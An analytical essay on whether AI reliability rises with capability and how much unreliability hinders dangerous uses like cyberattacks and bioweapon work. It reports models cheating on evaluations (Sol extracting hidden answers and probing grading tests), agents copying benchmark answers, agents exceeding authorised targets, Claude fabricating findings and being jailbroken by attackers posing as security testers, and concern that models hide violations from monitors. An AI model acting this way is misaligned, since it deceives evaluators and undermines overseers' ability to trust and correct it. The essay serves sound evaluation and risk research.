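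*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025, is a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. They disagreed about how suddenly AI's effects will arrive, and Narayanan explained why he isn't more worried by capable AI. He said that people should assume every model will be capable of escaping its developer's control and copying itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He feared that trying to keep the world out of a dangerous state altogether makes it fragile, because a barrier that holds until a very powerful model gets past it leaves people unprepared. If weak models spread first, people can build defences and strengthen them gradually.

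If that is right, unreliability is a poor safeguard, and fixing it reduces safety less than advocates of restraint think. Cotra replied that the argument assumes that defenders who start early will keep up with attackers, and that a clear warning will come before it is too late. She wasn't sure about the first assumption, because powerful misaligned AIs might coordinate with one another, so people couldn't count on some AIs to keep the others in check. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both, and said that if no warning came, it would most likely be because people hadn't measured the right things.

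He also said it would count against his view if attackers gained more than defenders as AI became more capable, in cybersecurity for example. That would suggest a level of capability at which to consider slowing development. In April 2025 he saw no evidence of this in any domain, although he thought the world was already badly prepared for pandemics. Even if AI could help amateurs make a biological weapon, he would rather have governments control the necessary materials than stop AI development. When Cotra pressed him, he conceded that some form of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the capability from attackers.

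Cotra also questioned the idea of a gap between capability and reliability, which Narayanan had listed among the reasons why useful personal assistants hadn't followed soon after GPT-4. Cotra suggested that unreliable agents may lack one or two particular capabilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes or learning from a few examples. A model that reached human level at these skills could then become reliable at many jobs at once, and developers wouldn't have to remove errors one application at a time. Narayanan thought slow improvement more likely, but agreed that the idea of a gap doesn't require it.

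If Cotra is right, a fix for unreliability would apply to nearly every use of AI, and the refund desk and the intruder would get it at the same time. They might not adopt it equally fast, though. She argued that regulation and people's preferences will slow down helpful uses of AI, especially in fields such as medicine and law, but won't restrain illegitimate uses in the same way. Narayanan's gradual build-up of defences would then be hardest to achieve where it mattered most.

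Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreement on what to watch. Cotra imagined looking inside AI companies and finding that they had begun to let AI systems lead teams and move large sums of money. Narayanan said such a finding would substantially change his views. He strongly supported that kind of transparency, and asked why anyone would push for restrictions on open models if they couldn't first win transparency, a much milder measure.

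## Do reliability scores rise with general capability?

Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about whether unreliability is a separate problem or the result of a few missing capabilities. Test scores can show whether more capable models also score better on reliability and safety, but they can't settle that disagreement. Some reliability and safety scores rise almost in step with capability, while others barely change or fall.

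### Safety benchmarks in 2024

Ren and colleagues gave each model a single score for general capability. They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine, logic and common sense. They rescaled the tests to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum was the capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variance in the results. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

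Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer. They report rank correlations as percentages, where 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

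| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Understanding text chosen to trip models up | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
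| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For the two calibration rows, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, in place of the capability score.

MT-Bench consists of 80 conversational questions, and a language model grades the answers by standards meant to match human preferences. Its scores correlated highly with general capability, which supports the suspicion that aligning a model with people's preferences overlaps with making it more capable. The scores also correlated at 79.8% with the computing power used in training, so a developer could expect a better "alignment" score just from training a model with more computing power.

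The security results go the other way. In 2024, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They also knew much more that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. WMDP, the test used to measure this knowledge, consists of exam questions, so it doesn't show how dependably a model could help with an actual attack.

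About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues found that they couldn't predict which ones just by thinking, as the two calibration measures illustrate.

### The Princeton experiments

The models in that comparison were chatbots from 2024 or earlier, and most of the tests only asked them questions. Rabanser and colleagues provide a partial check on newer models working as agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

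The agents worked on two benchmarks. One was the airline part of τ-bench, cut down to 26 tasks because the remaining 24 contained errors. The other was GAIA, with 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times. The Princeton group then made the conditions harder by rewording each instruction five times, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changing field names and date formats.

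After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked each run for violations such as refunding more than the customer had paid or skipping an identity check. The Princeton group set the randomness of a model's output to zero where the model allowed it. Some variation remained because busy servers don't always do the same arithmetic in the same order. The group acknowledges that the zero setting may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

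Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models also broke fewer constraints. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

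Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Some small models also score well on consistency because an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. This is probably why some agents became more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

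### How accuracy gets into the scores

As the first section showed, outcome consistency has to approach 1 as accuracy approaches 100%. The Brier score depends on accuracy even more directly. If c is the agent's stated confidence on a task and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Princeton version is

P = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and always reports 60% confidence, while another succeeds on 90% and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither agent's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. For an agent like this with accuracy a, one minus the Brier score is 1 − a(1 − a), which gives 0.76 for the first agent and 0.91 for the second, and the whole difference comes from accuracy. Ren and colleagues warn against using the Brier score to compare models, though they accept it for comparing calibration methods on a single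 model. The Princeton group use it as their only measure of predictability when they calculate overall reliability, so it makes up a third of the total.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores of all 15 agents, which makes it possible to repeat Ren and colleagues' kind of comparison. These are the rank correlations with accuracy, calculated from the tracker's rounded figures:

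| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 88% |
| Brier score | 90% |
| Calibration | 85% |
| Discrimination | 42% |
| Safety | 85% |
| Robustness | 50% |
| Outcome consistency | 57% |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 19% |

With only 15 agents, several from the same model families, a correlation of 50% or less could easily be due to chance. The overall reliability score still clearly correlates with accuracy, though much of that correlation comes from the Brier score. Averaging only consistency and robustness lowers the correlation from 88% to about 65%.

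The 85% for calibration is surprising next to the 20% that Ren and colleagues found with a similar measure. Part of the explanation may be that agents tend to report high confidence whether they succeed or fail. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 17% of the time and has a calibration error of 0.64, while the best-calibrated agent succeeds 75% of the time and has an error of 0.07. If both are overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence is almost the same, at about 81% and 82%. Calibration can then improve just because accuracy rises, without any change in confidence. Rabanser and colleagues think that training has become better at reducing overconfidence. That may also be true, but averages like these can't distinguish the two explanations.

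Outcome consistency follows a U shape as accuracy increases. It is 0.80 for the agent with 17% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50% and 0.87 for one with 79%. A single correlation describes this pattern badly, because consistency can fall as a weak agent improves and then rise as it becomes strong.

Rank correlation also does not measure the size of the gains. The six most accurate agents range from 67% to 80% in accuracy, yet their overall reliability is between 0.84 and 0.87. So the Princeton group can be right that reliability has improved only slightly, even though more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable.

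Developers have begun to publish results from repeated runs. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without the average success rate, we can't tell whether the model failed the other questions every time or only sometimes.

### Time horizons

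METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes reliability in its measure of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first measures or estimates how long experts take on each of its software tasks. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a smooth curve that predicts the success rate from task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

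When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This seems to conflict with the Princeton finding that reliability has hardly improved.

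The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in 2025 that helps. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing then halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as in radioactive decay. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h × log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 0.32h. So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, however capable the model is.

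Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, doesn't fit Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. METR originally put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes and a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks. The agent therefore failed on short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate would suggest.

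The data behind this comparison are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after publishing both figures. But the prediction also failed for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first figures for it were about 14.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 63 minutes for the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial guide, gives a lower 50% figure of about 12 hours, but even that makes the ratio only about 0.09.

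One likely reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same failure rate per minute, it would succeed on all six runs for at most 7% of them. GPT-5 was therefore closer to agent A in the first section, which always solves the same tasks, than to agent B. Mixing easy and hard tasks also flattens the curve and pushes the 80% horizon below 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

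The failure rate may also change during a task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that failures compound non-linearly with task length. That alone is consistent with Ord's model, in which success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. But in some of the studies it cites, web agents' success rates could fall from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating themselves. These results suggest that long tasks are harder than Ord's model predicts, whereas Opus 4.5's figures differ from the model mainly on short tasks.

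The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. Extending a logistic curve like METR's through the 50% and 80% horizons puts it at about 7 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but there is little direct evidence at the success rates agents would need for high-stakes work.

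### Flat and rising at once

Despite its poor fit, Ord's model shows how reliability can rise on one measure while staying flat on another. In the model, if an agent's 50% horizon doubles from 4 to 8 hours, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 84% to 92%, so its failure rate on them roughly halves. But its success rate on tasks as long as its 50% horizon is still 50%, by definition, and its 80% horizon is still 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

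The effect on the Princeton measure of outcome consistency is stranger. Suppose a benchmark has tasks of 1, 4 and 16 hours in equal numbers, and the agent's chance of success on each is exactly what Ord's model predicts:

| Task length | Success, 4-hour horizon | Success, 8-hour horizon | Consistency, 4-hour horizon | Consistency, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 92% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
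| 4 hours | 50% | 71% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 16 hours | 6% | 25% | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Average | 47% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The agent gets better at tasks of every length, yet its average consistency falls because it now sometimes succeeds at the 16-hour tasks, which it used to fail almost every time. Researchers who keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones will keep testing agents on the tasks with the most mixed results. They may therefore keep finding low consistency, even as people who give the agents the same work each month see fewer failures.

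The rise on short tasks may be smaller than in this example. Doubling the horizon from 4 to 8 hours raises success on a one-hour task from 69% to 77% if success follows a logistic curve with the slope implied by Opus 4.5's two horizons. That cuts failures by about a quarter instead of half.

Gains on METR's tasks may also carry over poorly to ordinary work, since most of those tasks can be scored automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, which show the 80% horizon growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the slower growth to the messiness of real work, but the data cover only a few months at one company.

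Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements that November, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

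These results are some evidence against treating general capability as a single quantity. Ren and colleagues' capability score worked well on 12 tests with answer keys, but it might capture much less of the variation in scores if half of the tests required judgement.

### When the model cheats

Whether a model obeys the rules of a test also affects how capable it appears. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

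METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts. Without the chance to cheat, the model might have solved all of the tasks it cheated on, or none of them. For Sol, dropping the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

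A model with better constraint reliability would have produced a clearer measurement of its capability. It might also have appeared more capable under METR's usual rule, because it would have honestly attempted the tasks that Sol lost by cheating. So if a later model has a longer horizon, some of the increase could come from obeying the rules more often. METR instead judged Sol using OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, which suggested that it wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

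Other tests have had the same problem. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes, according to Metavert. The Princeton group found that its agents could access the GAIA answers in a file stored with the task, and that many went straight to copies of the answers online. The group has since blocked access to both.

Safety scores could also rise with capability if more capable models are better at hiding their violations. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

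### Correlation and cause

Even with perfect measurements, comparing models wouldn't show why two scores rise together. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Rule-keeping and capability rose together, but OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so it had a strong reason to train against this behaviour. The improvement could come from such training, from general capability or from both. It is also the company's own result on a single test.

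Two properties can be strongly correlated and still be separable. Calibration and accuracy have an 85% correlation across the Princeton agents, but calibration can be improved without changing accuracy in at least one case. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident in every answer and is right 60% of the time. A short program could replace each "90%" with "60%". The agent would then be perfectly calibrated on similar tasks, and its answers would be the same as before.

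## How much does unreliability hinder dangerous use?

An agent that fails at four in ten tasks would be bad at processing refunds, but it might still be useful for breaking into computer systems. That depends on how many steps the attack has, whether the attacker can try again, and what happens after a failure.

### Long chains

Suppose an attack has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the whole attempt succeeds with probability

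qⁿ

An agent with a 96.3% success rate per step would complete a 32-step task about 30% of the time, while one with a 98.4% rate would complete it about 60% of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles an attacker's chance of success. At 90% per step, the agent would finish only about 3% of the time. The same figures apply to a legitimate 32-step task.

The number 32 comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI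 cyber capability advancing?* reported a success rate of 6 in 10 for a newer version of the model.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished a second simulated network that no model had completed before, so the improvement was probably real, but 30% and 60% are rough estimates.

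The April results also fit the formula only loosely. If every step carried the same risk, an agent with a 30% chance of finishing would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its seven failed runs must have averaged nearly 18 steps each, while the formula predicts about 12. This could be luck too, or a few hard steps late in the attack could have caused most of the failures. In that case, the attacker would still lack a particular skill even if the agent made fewer careless errors. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that its results can't show whether a model stalls because it can't do the next step or because it can't sustain a long operation.

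Agents can notice that a step has failed and try it again, so it is often too harsh to assume that one mistake ends the attempt. Suppose an agent gets any step right 70% of the time. With one try per step, it would finish all 32 steps about once in 90,000 attempts. With up to three tries per step, it gets past each step 97.3% of the time and finishes 42% of its attempts. Cotra suggested that unreliable agents might lack the ability to notice and correct mistakes. On a long task, that ability can raise the success rate far more than a small improvement in first-try accuracy.

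### Trying again

An attacker may also be able to start the whole attack over. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Doubling the success rate to 60% raises this to 99.99% and cuts the average number of attempts needed from 3.3 to 1.7, but the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within ten attempts at the lower rate.

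Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length run at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two models. Ten runs would cost between about $12 and $850. Retries only help an agent that has some chance of success, though, and the two downloadable models didn't get as far as the leading closed ones.

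Agents A and B from the first section both succeed 60% of the time, but over five attempts B solves 99% of the tasks at least once, while A solves only the same 60%. Making B as consistent as A would suit the shop but make the agent less useful to an intruder who can retry. Consistency gains at a fixed average success rate are therefore an exception to the argument that more reliable AI is always more useful to everyone.

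But developers rarely improve consistency that way. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared generations of models, including ten that AISI had tested on 71 hacking challenges. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more challenges within reach and solved those in a larger share of runs. Both gains were greatest on the harder challenges. So real models have become more consistent as their average success has risen, and an intruder benefits from both.

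McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models benefit less from starting over. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total computing. Ten attempts gave better results on average, but the advantage shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On a set of 12 hard mathematics problems, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. If hacking follows the same pattern, attackers who get only one chance will gain the most from newer models, since persistent attackers could already make up for failures by retrying.

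Retrying works only if the attacker can recognise success. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each question, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by only 9 without it, even though a question counted as solved if any of the answers was right. An agent breaking into a network gets this kind of feedback automatically, because it either gets in or doesn't, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks whether it worked.

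### Getting caught

Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and each failure carries a chance d that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. Otherwise the attacker tries again. An attempt leads to another one with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the chance of eventual success is p divided by 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which simplifies to

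p / (p + d − pd)

The table gives this chance for agents of different reliability:

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | 30% success per attempt | 60% success per attempt | 90% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 94% | 99% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% | 95% |
| 100% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

A patient attacker doesn't need a reliable agent if the target never notices failed attempts. Reliability matters more as defences improve, and most when the attacker gets only one try.

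The attacker's odds of succeeding before being caught are p/(1 − p) divided by d, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that defenders catch a failure. Raising p from 30% to 60% multiplies these odds by 3.5, so defenders would have to become 3.5 times as likely to catch each failure to keep the odds the same. A security team that catches 10% of failures could in principle do this by catching 35%, but a team that already catches half would need to catch 175%, which is impossible. Better detection can therefore offset only some of the gain in attackers' reliability, and beyond that defenders have to make the attacks themselves harder.

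Detection doesn't reverse the comparison between agents A and B unless the attacker can plan ahead. With d at 50%, B eventually succeeds at 75% of tasks and A at 60%. But an attacker who could rehearse on a private copy of each target would learn which six tasks A always solves, attempt only those, and never set off an alarm by failing.

The formula leaves out attacks that defenders stop before they succeed. It also treats every failure as equally risky, although a security team that finds traces of one attempt will probably look harder for the next. But it explains why the results on The Last Ones are hard to apply to real networks. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so d was zero. Under those conditions, improving from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 made almost no difference for a persistent attacker, but the same improvement could matter a great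 deal on a well-defended network.

### Which dangerous tasks tolerate failure

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, lists reliability among the things that make an AI capability significantly dangerous, alongside speed, scale, concealment and the number of people who can use it. How much reliability matters depends on what a failure costs and how soon the attacker finds out about it:

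| Dangerous use | What a failure costs | When the attacker finds out | How much unreliability protects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in a private copy of some software | Computing time | Almost at once | Very little |
| Sending fraudulent messages to thousands of people | One person who doesn't reply | Within days | Little |
| Spying on one particular organisation for months | Discovery and loss of access | Often too late | A lot |
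| Making a dangerous virus | Weeks of work, scarce materials, possible infection | After days or weeks | A lot against a novice, less against a skilled laboratory |
| A model escaping its developer's control | Perhaps its only chance | When the developer responds | A lot, if the developer is watching |

Unreliability protects people least from crimes in which the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations, and the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking into at least one is 96%.

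The entry for viruses depends on who is doing the work. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which scientists used AI to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A failure rate of about 95% was acceptable because the laboratory could test hundreds of designs. The scientists were experts using specially trained models, and a novice with one set of materials couldn't have made so many failed attempts.

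### An espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group of attackers who depended on an unreliable agent in 2025. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

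Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Unreliability doesn't seem to have been a large obstacle for this group. In one stage that Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. In both, the person spent the time reviewing the agent's findings and approving the next move. Even if all of this time was needed because the agent was unreliable, it was small compared with the labour the agent saved. Unreliability might have hindered a less skilled group more, because its members would have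 found it harder to spot a false claim.

The report doesn't state how many false claims there were, how many intrusions failed because of them, or whether testing invented login details set off any alarms. Estimating p or d for a real campaign would require this information.

Attacking many organisations at once gave GTG-1002 some protection against failure, but all its attacks ran through Anthropic's service. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered its detection systems, and it banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Detection by the provider could therefore end attacks on organisations that had noticed nothing. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines don't face this risk.

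The case also shows that task reliability can help attackers while constraint reliability hinders them. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the attackers got past this by claiming to work for security companies and to be testing defences. Claude's failure to refuse made the campaign possible, but its mistakes made the attackers' work harder, so correcting only the mistakes would have helped them.

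Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* points out that the company didn't explain why it linked the group to Beijing. The article also mentions an earlier study by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University in which almost none of the popular language models could attack a network of several machines on their own. A researcher at the security company Black Duck asked why Anthropic's safeguards had been so ineffective.

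Anthropic also uses the case to argue that defenders need capable models such as Claude, which gives it more reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities than to invent errors. Its account of Claude's false findings is therefore probably one of the more trustworthy parts of the report. Language models of that period commonly made such errors, so the account is plausible even if Anthropic also wanted to reassure readers that fully autonomous attacks were still some way off.

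### From some attempts to all of them

Unreliability may hinder attackers much less with newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a more secure simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row in about one in 20 such tests. We therefore can't tell from these results whether an agent nearly always works or fails about one run in five.

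A model's reliability on one network is also a poor guide to its reliability on another. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing one network, The Last Ones, in July but failed at another, Zero Energy, every time. Retrying at that success rate would not have helped an attacker, who needed a better model.

Once a model succeeds every time, further progress makes its attacks faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A faster attack also leaves defenders less time to notice it.

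AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. A mistake in the network's set-up made the task easier than AISI had intended, because it gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. Help Net Security adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks, and that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

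Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was similarly cautious. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

AISI has now measured a success rate close to 100% on one fairly secure network, but nobody was defending it. With so few failures, the chance of catching each one would hardly matter. Defenders would have to notice the attack while it was working, and 15 hours might be long enough for an alert team to do so. In April, the best model finished an attack on a much weaker network in 3 of 10 attempts. If progress from occasional to regular success takes only eight months, unreliability gives defenders some time to prepare but not much lasting protection.

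### Novices with chatbots and agents

Unreliable advice may be a bigger problem for people who can't tell when it is wrong. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people up to eight hours to work on hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and even participants with some technical background found the harder challenges very difficult.

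In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two Anthropic models current in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

One likely reason is that an agent can run a command, see that it failed, and try something else. A novice relaying instructions from a chatbot may not know whether the advice was wrong or they followed it badly. This would be the same advantage as three tries per step in the earlier example. But the models had also improved since the first study, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from letting the agent act directly. Sperisen and colleagues note that the challenges had no active defenders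 and expect future tests to need them.

In a laboratory, a language model usually has to rely on a person to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

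Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with individual tasks. For example, 69% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

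The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There is some evidence that unreliable advice was part of the problem. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with the models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

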